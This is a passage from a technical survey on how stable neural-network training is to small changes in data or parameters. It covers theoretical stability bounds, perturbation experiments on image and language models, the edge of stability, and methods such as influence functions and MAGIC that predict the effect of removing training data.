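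When λ is near zero, the additions accumulate as in the convex bound, and for L = 1 the resulting uniform stability is at least a quarter of Hardt and colleagues' upper bound. A positive λ gives a lower bound of 1/(16μn) for strongly convex losses, which shrinks with n at the same rate as the upper bound. When λ is negative and the step size is constant, the difference between the runs grows exponentially in T. A useful bound for non-convex losses with constant steps must therefore assume more than smoothness and bounded gradients.

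Zhang and colleagues reduce the non-convex bound for shrinking steps from order T^(a/(1+a))/n to order T^a/n^(1+a), where a = βc, and prove that the new rate is the best possible. The new bound is smaller over a wide range of training lengths, such as from n to n¹⁰ steps.

Worst cases of this kind may be rare in practice. Zhang and colleagues remark that a model's performance on new data does not usually worsen in proportion to training time, though the convex bound allows this. Measurements of neural networks also show much less divergence than the non-convex recursion permits.

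### Stochastic and full-batch descent

For convex losses, SGD and full-batch gradient descent have the same stability bounds. Charles and Papailiopoulos construct a non-convex problem where the two behave differently. The model predicts w²x² + wx from an input x, where w is its only parameter, and is trained with squared error. The average loss has two valleys, with a peak between them at w ≈ 0.598. Half of the shared examples have lower loss in one valley, and half have lower loss in the other. The two datasets differ in one example, whose loss at the peak slopes slightly one way in the first dataset and slightly the other way in the second.

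When full-batch gradient descent starts close enough to the peak, the gradients of the shared examples nearly cancel. The direction of descent then depends on the single changed example, so the two runs descend into different valleys. Their final losses on one of the examples differ by at least ½, however large the dataset is.

SGD takes its first step on a single example. With probability (n − 1)/n, both datasets share this example, and its loss has a slope of about 0.49 in one direction or the other. With a step size of 1, both runs then move about half a unit to the same side of the peak and settle in the same valley. They separate only if the first example is the changed one, so the expected difference in loss is of order 1/n.

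The instability of full-batch descent depends on where it starts. One example can outweigh the slope from the shared examples only within a distance of order 1/n from the peak. A start drawn at random from a wide interval would rarely fall there, so with small steps the average difference would also be of order 1/n. SGD's advantage in this example is that its expected difference is low even when it starts near the peak.

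### Losses with corners

The convex bound requires a smooth loss, so it does not cover losses with corners, such as |θ|. If two runs are at θ = 0.001 and θ = −0.001, one gradient step on this loss with a step size of 0.01 moves them to −0.009 and 0.009. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018, even though both runs use the same example.

Bassily and colleagues show that convexity still limits this growth. The gradients at two points of a convex loss never push the points directly apart, so a shared example can add at most 4α²L² to the squared distance. After T steps, these additions amount to a distance of at most 2αL√T. For two sequences of convex objectives with gradient gaps of at most aₜ, their general result is

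δ_T ≤ 2L√(Σ αₜ²) + 2 Σ αₜaₜ

For one replaced example and a constant step size, this gives a bound of 4L(α√T + αT/n) for both full-batch descent and SGD. In the numerical example, the bound is about 12.7, more than 300 times the smooth bound of 0.04. Nearly all of it comes from the α√T term, which does not shrink as the dataset grows.

The extra term is unavoidable when the model has enough parameters. In Bassily and colleagues' lower-bound construction, the shared loss is flat around the starting point but has a corner nearby, where many linear pieces meet. The run without the changed example never moves. In the other run, the changed example gives the parameters a tiny push over the corner. Each later step moves them a distance α in a direction perpendicular to the earlier steps, so after T such steps they are about α√T from their starting point.

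The standard step size for a single pass through the data is proportional to 1/√n, which makes the bound useless here. Taking about n² steps with a smaller step size, of order n^(−3/2), reduces the bound to order 1/√n and still fits the data well. For 50,000 examples, that means about 2.5 billion steps.

### Changing the optimiser's settings

Early stopping reduces the convex bound directly, because it reduces the sum of the step sizes. It also limits movement along flat directions of a strongly convex loss. In a direction with curvature h, adding a constant g to the slope moves a full-batch run by

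(g/h)(1 − (1 − αh)ᵀ)

after T steps. For small αhT, this is about αTg, whatever the curvature. In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the exact minimum moved by 0.01 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one. A run of 100 steps with α = 0.1 also moves by 0.01 in the steep direction, but by only 0.095 in the flat one.

Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the parameters by 1 − αλ at each step. For a convex loss, it adds curvature that gives μ = λ, so in the numerical example λ = 0.1 reduces the bound from 0.04 to 0.0004. For a non-convex loss, Hardt and colleagues show that the expansion factor falls from 1 + αβ to 1 + α(β − λ). Contraction is guaranteed only if λ exceeds β, which is 10 in the example, and a penalty that strong would prevent the model from learning most of what it could from the data.

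Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit C to that length. With step size α, each use of the changed example can then add at most 2αC to the distance between the two runs. The rest of the convex argument does not automatically apply, because clipping can change the relative size of gradients at different points. With more than one parameter, a clipped step on a shared example can increase the distance between the runs even if the loss is convex. Combining clipping with random noise gives guarantees that do not require convexity.

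Hardt and colleagues also analyse dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. They model it as setting some components of each gradient to zero. If this multiplies the gradient's length by a fraction s on average, sL replaces L in their bounds.

Averaging the parameters over all steps of a run halves the convex bound, to about αLT/n, because the average includes early parameters, which the changed example has had few steps to affect. In the numerical example, the bound falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

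### Using the actual training loss

For linear regression with unlimited parameters, the gradient bound L is infinite, and for deep networks it can be extremely large. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replace it with the training loss along the run. They use the fact that a smooth loss that is never negative satisfies ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2βℓ, so an example with a low loss must have a small gradient. For convex losses, the expected distance is then at most

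(2√(2β)/n) Σ αₜ E√F(θₜ)

With β = 10, a training loss of 0.05 gives the same bound as L = 1. If the loss stays at 0.0005, the bound is ten times smaller, or 0.004 in the numerical example. A run that starts from a good model also gets a smaller bound because its losses are low from the beginning. Lei and Ying extend the analysis to cases where the average objective is convex but the losses on individual examples are not.

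These results concern average-case stability, so they average over replacement examples from the same source as the rest of the data. They do not cover an attacker, who can choose an example on which the model has a high loss and therefore a large gradient.

Properties of the data can also partly replace weight decay. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues obtain an average-case bound of order 1/n that does not grow with training time, with a weight decay penalty of only about 1/n⁴. The data must satisfy a condition on their Rayleigh quotients, which measure curvature along given directions.

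### The cost of faster convergence

Most ways to improve stability slow down training or make the model fit the data less closely. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018) prove in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* that some such trade-off is unavoidable. The optimisation error is the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum. A model's expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by at most the optimisation error plus the uniform stability. Because a dataset of n examples contains limited information, no procedure can guarantee an excess below order 1/√n on every problem with a smooth convex loss. The sum of optimisation error and uniform stability therefore cannot fall below that order either. For strongly convex losses, the limit is of order 1/n.

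After T steps on n examples, full-batch gradient descent has an optimisation error of order 1/T and uniform stability of order T/n. The two are equal at about √n steps, where both are of order 1/√n. Nesterov's accelerated method, which uses momentum to converge faster, has an optimisation error of order 1/T². For quadratic losses, Chen and colleagues prove that its uniform stability is at most of order T²/n. The two terms are then equal at about n^(1/4) steps, again at order 1/√n. For 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, acceleration reduces the number of steps from 100 to 10 but leaves the sum of the two terms unchanged.

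Momentum adds a fraction m of the previous update to the current one. Each gradient therefore keeps acting on later steps, and its total weight is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m), or 10 when m = 0.9. The growth recursion also becomes harder to use, because two runs with the same parameters can have different velocities (accumulated updates) and will then separate at the next step even if they process the same example. Li and Daescu (2026), in *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability*, handle this for strongly convex losses by tracking the differences in parameters and velocity together. They look for a weighted combination of the two that shrinks at each shared step, and show that a computer can search for suitable weights.

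Chen and colleagues conjectured that their T²/n bound for Nesterov's method holds for all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren later refuted this by showing that the effect of one changed example can grow at least exponentially with the number of steps. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, obtain a better result for SGD with a fixed momentum m below 1. A fixed m is closer to common practice than Nesterov's original schedule, where m approaches 1. For smooth convex losses, their average-case bound matches the one for plain SGD up to a factor of order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2), which is about 32 for m = 0.9 and 1,000 for m = 0.99.

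## How sensitive the training of real neural networks is

For a smooth but non-convex loss, the growth recursion allows the distance between two matched runs to grow by a factor of up to 1 + αβ at every step. Only experiments can show how close real networks come to this limit. Researchers usually make a small change to one of two identical networks, continue training both in exactly the same way, and compare the results.

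### Loss barriers

Parameter distance does not show whether two networks finished in the same valley of the loss. Experimenters therefore also evaluate the loss at points along the straight line between the two trained parameter vectors, θ and θ′. The loss barrier is the largest value, for a between 0 and 1, of

F(aθ + (1 − a)θ′) − aF(θ) − (1 − a)F(θ′)

The loss barrier between two networks is how far the loss rises, along the straight path between their parameters, above a straight line drawn between its two end values. A convex loss has a barrier of zero, so a positive barrier proves that the loss is not convex between the two networks. A non-convex loss can also have no barrier along a particular path, so a barrier of zero does not prove convexity. Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero.

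In 2020, Frankle, Dziugaite, Roy and Carbin tested how sensitive training is by training two copies of a network with different batch orders and random image alterations. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) recounts that the copies ended in different minima unless the network was LeNet, a small model for reading handwritten digits. Copies that started from the same pre-trained weights, however, ended in the same minimum. Because the batch orders and alterations differed throughout training, the experiment could not separate their effect from training's own tendency to amplify small differences.

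### The spawn-and-perturb experiment

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network until step t.
2. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the copy's parameters.
3. Train both networks to the end with the same batches, the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic. Without the perturbation, they would remain exactly identical.
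4. Measure the parameter distance and the loss barrier between them.

Some perturbations were random noise spread over all directions. Others followed the gradient of a randomly chosen batch, which amounts to one extra training step and so resembles a change in the data. Perturbation sizes are given relative to the size of the network's initial weights.

The main experiments used ResNet-20, an image classifier, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A perturbation of 0.01 per cent at the start of training produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight was also enough, though the change was smaller than the rounding differences that normally arise between runs on the same hardware. The same perturbations caused much smaller barriers when applied 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10 per cent affected the barrier.

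The early fall in sensitivity happened during warm-up, the first 2 per cent of training. The step size rises to its maximum during warm-up, so shrinking steps cannot explain the fall. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar transition with a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. Networks perturbed early in training went on to classify many test images differently, while those perturbed after a turning point mostly classified them the same way. The turning point was at about step 2,500 for one architecture and between steps 100 and 500 for another.

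The barriers do not seem to come from reordered neurons. Kwok and colleagues realigned the neurons of each pair with one of the methods from *Git Re-Basin*, and the barriers did not fall. A better alignment might still exist, but the networks' internal activations also differed more when the barrier was higher, which suggests they had learned different functions.

Several training settings affected sensitivity. A warm-up ten times longer reduced the barriers, as did a wider network with fewer layers. Combining these changes reduced them further but did not eliminate barriers after perturbations at the start of training. The Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter, made training less stable. According to the paper's main text, larger batches improved stability, but according to its appendix, they raised the barriers. The main text and appendix also conflict on weight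 decay.

Later in training, networks were less sensitive to random noise than to gradient perturbations of the same size, so tests with random noise probably underestimate the effect of changing the data.

### Why the growth is not exponential

In the linearised approximation, the Hessian is constant, so each step multiplies the difference along a direction with curvature h by the same factor, 1 − αh. If the absolute value of this factor is greater than 1, the difference grows exponentially, and the final distance is proportional to the initial perturbation.

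Kwok and colleagues observed neither behaviour. Distance and barrier did not grow exponentially over training, and perturbations of very different sizes produced almost the same curves. The clearest numbers come from ResNet-50, a larger classifier that they pre-trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. These are the results for perturbations near the start of fine-tuning, from the last pre-training checkpoint they report:

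| Size of perturbation | Final parameter distance | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

Making the perturbation a thousand times larger raised the final distance by only 2.5 per cent. Training thus amplified even a tiny difference, but stopped amplifying it at a distance that depended little on the size of the initial perturbation.

### Changing one example in a language model's training data

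In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) changed the data instead of the parameters. They trained 32 GPT-2 language models with 124 million parameters each, four for each of eight random seeds. For each seed, they compared an unchanged run with three runs in which they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200. Each run made a single pass through the data in 9,536 steps, so no run used the replaced row again.

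The distance between changed and unchanged runs, averaged over the seeds for one of the inserted passages, developed as follows:

| Step | Parameter distance |
|---|---|
| 199 | 0 |
| 249 | 1.38 |
| 299 | 8.72 |
| 5,049 | 219.7 |
| 9,535 | 236.9 |

The distance between the two runs grew about 170-fold after step 249, while both processed the same text. If steps on the same text never increased the distance, as in the convex bound, almost all of it would have appeared at step 200. The models' optimiser, AdamW, keeps running averages of past gradients, which prolong the direct effect of the replaced row, but they cannot explain growth over thousands of steps.

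The distance can have grown exponentially only at the beginning. Between steps 249 and 299, it increased by about 3.8 per cent per step. At that rate it would have reached about 10⁷⁷ by step 5,049, but by then it had nearly stopped growing.

Averaged over the three kinds of replacement text, the final distance was 44 per cent of the distance between runs with different seeds. The loss barrier was 0.15, only 3 per cent of the 4.93 barrier between seeds. The finished models' loss was about 3.2. Random keyboard characters moved the parameters as far as fluent prose did. Fifty steps after the change, the models predicted the inserted prose measurably better than models that had not seen it, but by the end of training Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. The parameter distance is therefore a poor measure of what the model learned from the example.

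### Same average loss, different answers

Many individual predictions can change even when the barrier is low and the average loss stays the same. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) perturbed a 77-million-parameter language model at ten points in a 5,000-step training run. After a weight perturbation of 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 and 200 more steps of training, the perturbed and unperturbed copies predicted a different most likely next token at 35.7 per cent of positions, although their average losses were nearly the same. On 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0 per cent. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed none of those answers.

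Changes in average loss can be this small because, in many predictions, the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probability. A slight shift then reverses their order but barely affects the loss. Generated text is more sensitive, since each changed token alters the input for all later ones. Only 0.8 per cent of the texts that the two copies generated were identical.

The effect was much weaker in OLMo-1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Its copies disagreed on about 2.3 per cent of tokens. Across three seeds, the small model's most sensitive tested checkpoints came between steps 1,500 and 3,500. Sensitivity therefore lasted far longer than the first half per cent of training that Kwok and colleagues identified in ResNet-20.

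Part of the later stability comes from the step-size schedule. Across the ten checkpoints of one run, the step size had a correlation of 0.98 with the difference between the two copies' updates 200 steps later. Smaller steps help because an SGD run moves at most αL per step, where α is the step size and L is the bound on the gradient norm. From any point in training, the two copies can therefore move apart by at most 2L times the sum of the remaining step sizes. If the step size falls linearly to zero, the second half of training accounts for a quarter of the sum over the whole run, and the last tenth accounts for 1 per cent.

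### Pre-trained networks

Fine-tuning is usually much more stable than training from scratch. In Kwok and colleagues' image experiments, fine-tuning from well-trained checkpoints kept the barriers at or below about 0.01 for perturbations of up to 1 per cent. Fine-tuning from very early checkpoints was closer in stability to training from random weights.

However, more pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of five language tasks, the last checkpoint produced the highest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo-1B on school mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pre-training. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to their pre-training data, but they did not test this explanation.

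Pairs of image classifiers trained from scratch had reliably higher barriers between them when they were farther apart, but distance and barrier height had little or no correlation for fine-tuned language models. A developer therefore can't tell whether a fine-tuned language model has left its original valley just from how far it has moved.

Leaving the valley is not always harmful. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) measured how large a fine-tuning step could be before it raised the loss on the pre-training data. Mixing more pre-training data into fine-tuning allowed larger steps without leaving the pre-trained valley. Staying in the valley gave better results on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but leaving it was better for mathematics problems.

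### The edge of stability

The convex bound limits the step size to 2/β to prevent overshooting. With a step size of α = 0.01, this allows a curvature h of up to 200. At 190, the factor 1 − αh is −0.9, so a difference in parameters changes sign and shrinks at each step. At 200, the factor is −1, and the difference keeps changing sign without shrinking. At 210, it is −1.1, which would make the difference more than 100 times larger after 50 steps.

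Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks tends to increase the largest Hessian eigenvalue until it reaches about this limit, 2/α (recounted in Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Pre-training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*). The eigenvalue then stays near 2/α for much of training. The loss rises on some steps but falls over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

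*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes why training usually does not diverge when the curvature exceeds 2/α. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and λ(θ) the curvature in that direction. The loss then contains a term ½λ(θ)x². Once λ exceeds 2/α, x flips sign at each step and grows. The gradient of the term with respect to the other parameters is ½x²∇λ, which has the same direction whether x is positive or negative. Gradient descent therefore moves the other parameters towards lower curvature, and does so more strongly as x grows. When λ falls below 2/α, the oscillation shrinks again. The linearised picture predicts divergence because it assumes a purely quadratic loss, whose curvature is constant and so cannot fall in this way.

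Reducing the step size restores the convex bound's safety margin only temporarily. Kwag and colleagues trained an image classifier to the edge of stability and then halved the step size in one copy, which doubled its curvature limit. That copy's curvature then rose to the new limit. Meanwhile, the copy with the original step size learned mislabelled and unusual examples faster, while the other made more progress on typical examples and those near the boundary between classes. The step size can therefore affect how strongly wrong labels influence a model, even when the dataset stays the same.

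### Do language models train at the edge?

For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the loss after rescaling each parameter as the optimiser does. Momentum also raises the limit, from 2/α to 38/α in the formula that Kalra and colleagues derive for the usual momentum setting of 0.9 and no weight decay. Hessian eigenvalues take too long to compute for large models, so they searched for the smallest step in the current update direction that would increase the loss. Dividing 2 by this step size gives an estimate of curvature from only five or six evaluations of the loss. With this method, they found that curvature continued to rise during training in OLMo-2 language models of up to 7 billion parameters.

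Cai and colleagues tested more directly whether training was at the edge. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, compensated for negative curvature, and simulated training with a range of step sizes. If the simulation began to diverge at a step size close to the one used in training, they counted the checkpoint as at the edge. They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 language-model runs, with 43 to 787 million parameters. Training was often at the edge, but not when batches were small or after the step size had fallen far enough.

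They also found negative curvature throughout pre-training. After warm-up, it was at most about a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. In a quadratic approximation, even weak negative curvature makes a difference along its direction grow at any step size. For plain gradient descent at the edge, negative curvature of that strength would multiply the difference by 1.2 per step. Real training remained stable, so the quadratic approximation must fail before the difference becomes large.

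The edge of stability takes a different form with Muon, a newer optimiser that replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a nearly orthogonal matrix. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a version without momentum in models of up to 1 billion parameters. A suitable measure of curvature still levelled off, but successive updates did not reverse direction as they would at the edge for a one-parameter quadratic loss. The factor of −1 therefore does not reliably predict how two Muon runs separate.

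### Generalisation bounds at the edge

Some generalisation bounds assume that training brings nearby parameter vectors closer together. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out that this contraction fails at the edge of stability. They instead bound the largest gap between training loss and expected loss on new data across all the parameter values that training continues to visit after a long time.

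Their bound depends on a quantity called the sharpness dimension. Each direction has an expansion rate, the logarithm of the most by which a step stretches it anywhere in the set, averaged over random batches. Adding these rates from the largest downwards gives the number of directions at which the total turns negative, with a fraction for the last one. Rates of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, for example, have running totals of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, so the dimension is 2 + 0.1/0.4 = 2.25. With losses between 0 and B, the main term of the bound is

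2B√(4D log(1/r)/n)

where D is the sharpness dimension and r is a small distance at which the proof approximates the set. This term is below B only if n exceeds 16D log(1/r), so the bound is informative only when the dimension is much smaller than the number of examples. In experiments with small image classifiers and GPT-2, the dimension generally correlated with the observed gap. The theorem does not limit how far one changed example moves the parameters.

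Tuci and colleagues also argue that nearby runs separate exponentially at the edge, which seems to conflict with Kwok and colleagues' measurements. The two are probably compatible, because the argument relies on a linear calculation for infinitesimal differences, which no longer applies once the runs are far enough apart for the curvature to differ between them.

### Which assumptions hold late in training

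Language-model pre-training is not strongly convex at any stage, because the loss keeps some negative curvature throughout. The assumption that shared steps never increase the distance between two copies also fails, even in fine-tuning without any barrier. The ResNet-50 copies ended about 39 apart after a perturbation of 0.001 per cent. The convex bounds therefore do not apply to these runs, although they may sometimes happen to be large enough to hold anyway.

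The step-size condition α ≤ 2/β is more likely to hold late in training, when the step size has fallen. Even when it holds, two runs can still move apart along directions of negative curvature.

The weaker assumption that both runs stay in the same valley often still holds. It is reasonable for image classifiers after the early phase of training and for fine-tuning from a well-trained image model, but it needs checking for language models. This assumption rules out the jumps between distant minima that make the effects of small changes unpredictable, but it does not guarantee positive curvature along the line between the two solutions, which the gradient-gap bound requires.

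Each SGD step moves a run's parameters by at most αL, whatever the curvature of the loss. This bound is loose over a full run but useful for changes made near the end, when the remaining steps are few and small. It also holds when an attacker chooses the changed examples, provided that L bounds the gradients on those examples too. The experiments above did not test that case, because they used random perturbations, ordinary batches and a few fixed passages of text.

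## Predicting the effect of a data change with derivatives

The bounds above cover every change of a given size, whereas a derivative estimates the effect of a particular change. It measures how the trained model responds to a very small change in the weight of one training example. Extrapolating from that response predicts, without retraining, how removing the example would affect the model. The prediction can be too small or too large, so it does not bound the actual effect.

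### Influence functions

Suppose we add a small extra weight ε to the loss on one training example z. The first-order shift formula, −εH⁻¹g, then applies with g equal to that example's gradient. Each of the n examples has weight 1/n in the objective, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n, and the parameters move by about

(1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*; z)

The loss on a test example z′ changes by about

(1/n) ∇ℓ(θ*; z′)·H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*; z)

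These expressions are influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to study how single observations affect an estimate. For the sample mean, with loss ½(θ − z)², the Hessian is 1 and the predicted shift from removing an observation z is (θ* − z)/n. The exact shift is (θ* − z)/(n − 1), so with 100 observations the prediction is 1 per cent too small.

Koh and Liang brought the method to machine learning in 2017. The Hessian of a model with d parameters has d² entries, so a large network's Hessian is too big to store or invert. They used an iterative method to approximate the vector H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*; z′) and took its dot product with the gradient of every training example. One such calculation ranks the training examples by their influence on one prediction. Their approach worked well on an image classifier with 2,600 parameters.

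### Why the formula failed in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the method's predictions with the actual effects for a range of networks. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had a zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse, so they had to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction (damping). Widening a similar network from 8 neurons to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15.

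In the ImageNet comparison, Basu and colleagues measured the effect of removing an image by training the finished model for two more passes without it. But two more passes with every image included lowered the loss on one of the two test images by 0.679, so the extra training could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

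- **Several minima.** The formula describes the minimum nearest the current parameters, but retraining from scratch may reach another.
- **Damping.** The added curvature acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** If the model has not reached a minimum, further training also changes it for reasons unrelated to the removed example.
- **Linearisation.** The true response to a change in weight is curved, and the formula follows its tangent.
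- **Solver error.** The iterative method only approximates H⁻¹∇ℓ.

In neural networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. All five parts were small for logistic regression with weight decay, where the objective is strongly convex and training reached the minimum.

Bae and colleagues then defined a modified objective that has none of the first three problems. It raises the loss on the removed example while penalising any change in the model's other training predictions or in its parameters. They removed random examples from a set of handwritten digits and obtained these rank correlations with the influence-function predictions:

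| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Influence functions estimate how the existing model would change if one example were removed from its training data and the model otherwise stayed as close as possible to its present state. This estimate is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it does not predict the result of retraining.

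Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adopted this interpretation for language models and replaced the Hessian with a damped approximation that has no negative eigenvalues. Calculating H⁻¹∇ℓ more accurately can also improve predictions. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, started from the fast approximation used for large models and refined it over a few hundred iterations. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of retraining without groups of examples reached about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. This is consistent with the small solver errors that Bae and colleagues found, because their experiments already used an iterative solver.

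### Differentiating every update

Unrolled differentiation needs neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates each update in turn. Give example z a weight w, normally 1, and let rₜ be the derivative of the parameters θₜ with respect to w. For SGD with one example per step,

rₜ₊₁ = (I − αHₜ)rₜ − α∇ℓ(θₜ; z)

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss used at step t, I is the identity matrix, and the last term appears only at steps that use z. This closely resembles the growth recursion for two matched runs, but with the actual curvature and gradient at each step in place of their worst-case values.

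Suppose a training run has one parameter, starts at θ₀ = 1, and takes two steps with α = 0.1. The first step uses example A, with loss ½(θ − 3)², and the second uses example B, with loss ¼θ⁴. We want to predict the effect of removing A.

1. At θ₀ = 1, the gradient of A's loss is −2. The step leads to θ₁ = 1.2, and r₁ = 0.2.
2. At θ₁ = 1.2, the gradient of B's loss is 1.2³ = 1.728, so θ₂ = 1.0272. The curvature is 3 × 1.2² = 4.32, which multiplies the derivative by 1 − 0.432 = 0.568. Hence r₂ = 0.568 × 0.2 = 0.1136.
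3. Removing A lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted result is 1.0272 − 0.1136 = 0.9136.

Retraining without A leaves the parameter at 1 after the first step and takes it to 0.9 after the second. The true change is −0.1272, while the derivative predicted −0.1136, which is about 11 per cent too small in magnitude. The prediction is off because the curvature of B's loss differs between 1 and 1.2. If we halve A's weight instead of removing A, the true change is −0.0603 and the prediction is −0.0568, so halving the change in weight cuts the error to about a quarter.

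The same multiplication can also run backwards, starting with the derivative of one chosen prediction with respect to the final parameters and multiplying by each step's factor in reverse order. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on that prediction, whereas the forward version needs a separate pass for each example.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that if SGD converges to a local minimum with suitably shrinking steps, the unrolled derivative approaches the influence function as training continues, apart from a component along flat directions. The loss need not be convex, but the proof requires training to converge quickly enough near the minimum and the removed example's gradient to have no component along flat directions. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods' predictions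 rose to about 0.9 late in training.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) made the exact calculation practical for networks with millions or billions of parameters. The method fixes all randomness, as in the matched runs above, so that the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. This is done to predict how this specific model would have turned out with different data. Without fixed randomness, even a perfect method could predict only an average over runs.

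A backward pass requires the parameters from every training step, and storing them all would take far too much space. For T training steps, MAGIC stores only about log T states and repeats the updates between them when it needs an intermediate state. This takes on the order of T log T steps of computation.

To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same randomness, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. With 1 per cent of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For instruction-tuning of the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC closely predicted the size of the losses as well as their order. The predictions became less accurate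 as they removed more data, up to 20 per cent, because the loss does not change linearly with the data weights.

The method requires training to be smooth in the data weights, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in weight should then roughly double its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth in this sense, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust them. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. This fits the evidence that networks are most sensitive early in training, but it leaves out how the data used in those first steps affects the model.

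### Long runs and large steps

MAGIC does not work well for every training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step backwards through the 30,518-step run. At that rate it would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the run, and 44.7 per cent of the scores exceeded the largest number the computer could represent. Limiting the size of the derivative made every score finite, but their correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two random seeds.

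The actual differences between matched runs levelled off in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, but a derivative, which describes an infinitesimal change, can keep growing. This mismatch probably explains why the limited scores also failed.

Predictions worked much better over short windows of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained for 100 more steps, and predicted only the effect of removing data from those steps. The typical correlation was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. For the smaller model, a 400-step window gave a correlation of −0.08, but batch size also varied with window length, so length may not be the only cause of the difference.

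The accuracy of these predictions also depends on the step size and the optimiser. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted the effect of leaving one example out of a single training step. Most earlier formulas assumed SGD, although developers usually train language models with AdamW. For GPT-2 at a step size of 10⁻⁴, using a formula for AdamW raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.37 to 0.73. For Llama 3.2-1B, the AdamW formula gave a correlation of 0.67 at a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ but only 0.28 at 6 × 10⁻⁶. Each step adds a linearisation error that grows with the step size, and these errors accumulate until training ends. Predictions are therefore most reliable for data used near the end of a run with small steps.

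### Many predictions at once

Each MAGIC calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so retraining takes less compute for a single removal. MAGIC is more useful for comparing many possible removals, since one calculation covers all of them for the chosen prediction. Studying 500 predictions separately, however, would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

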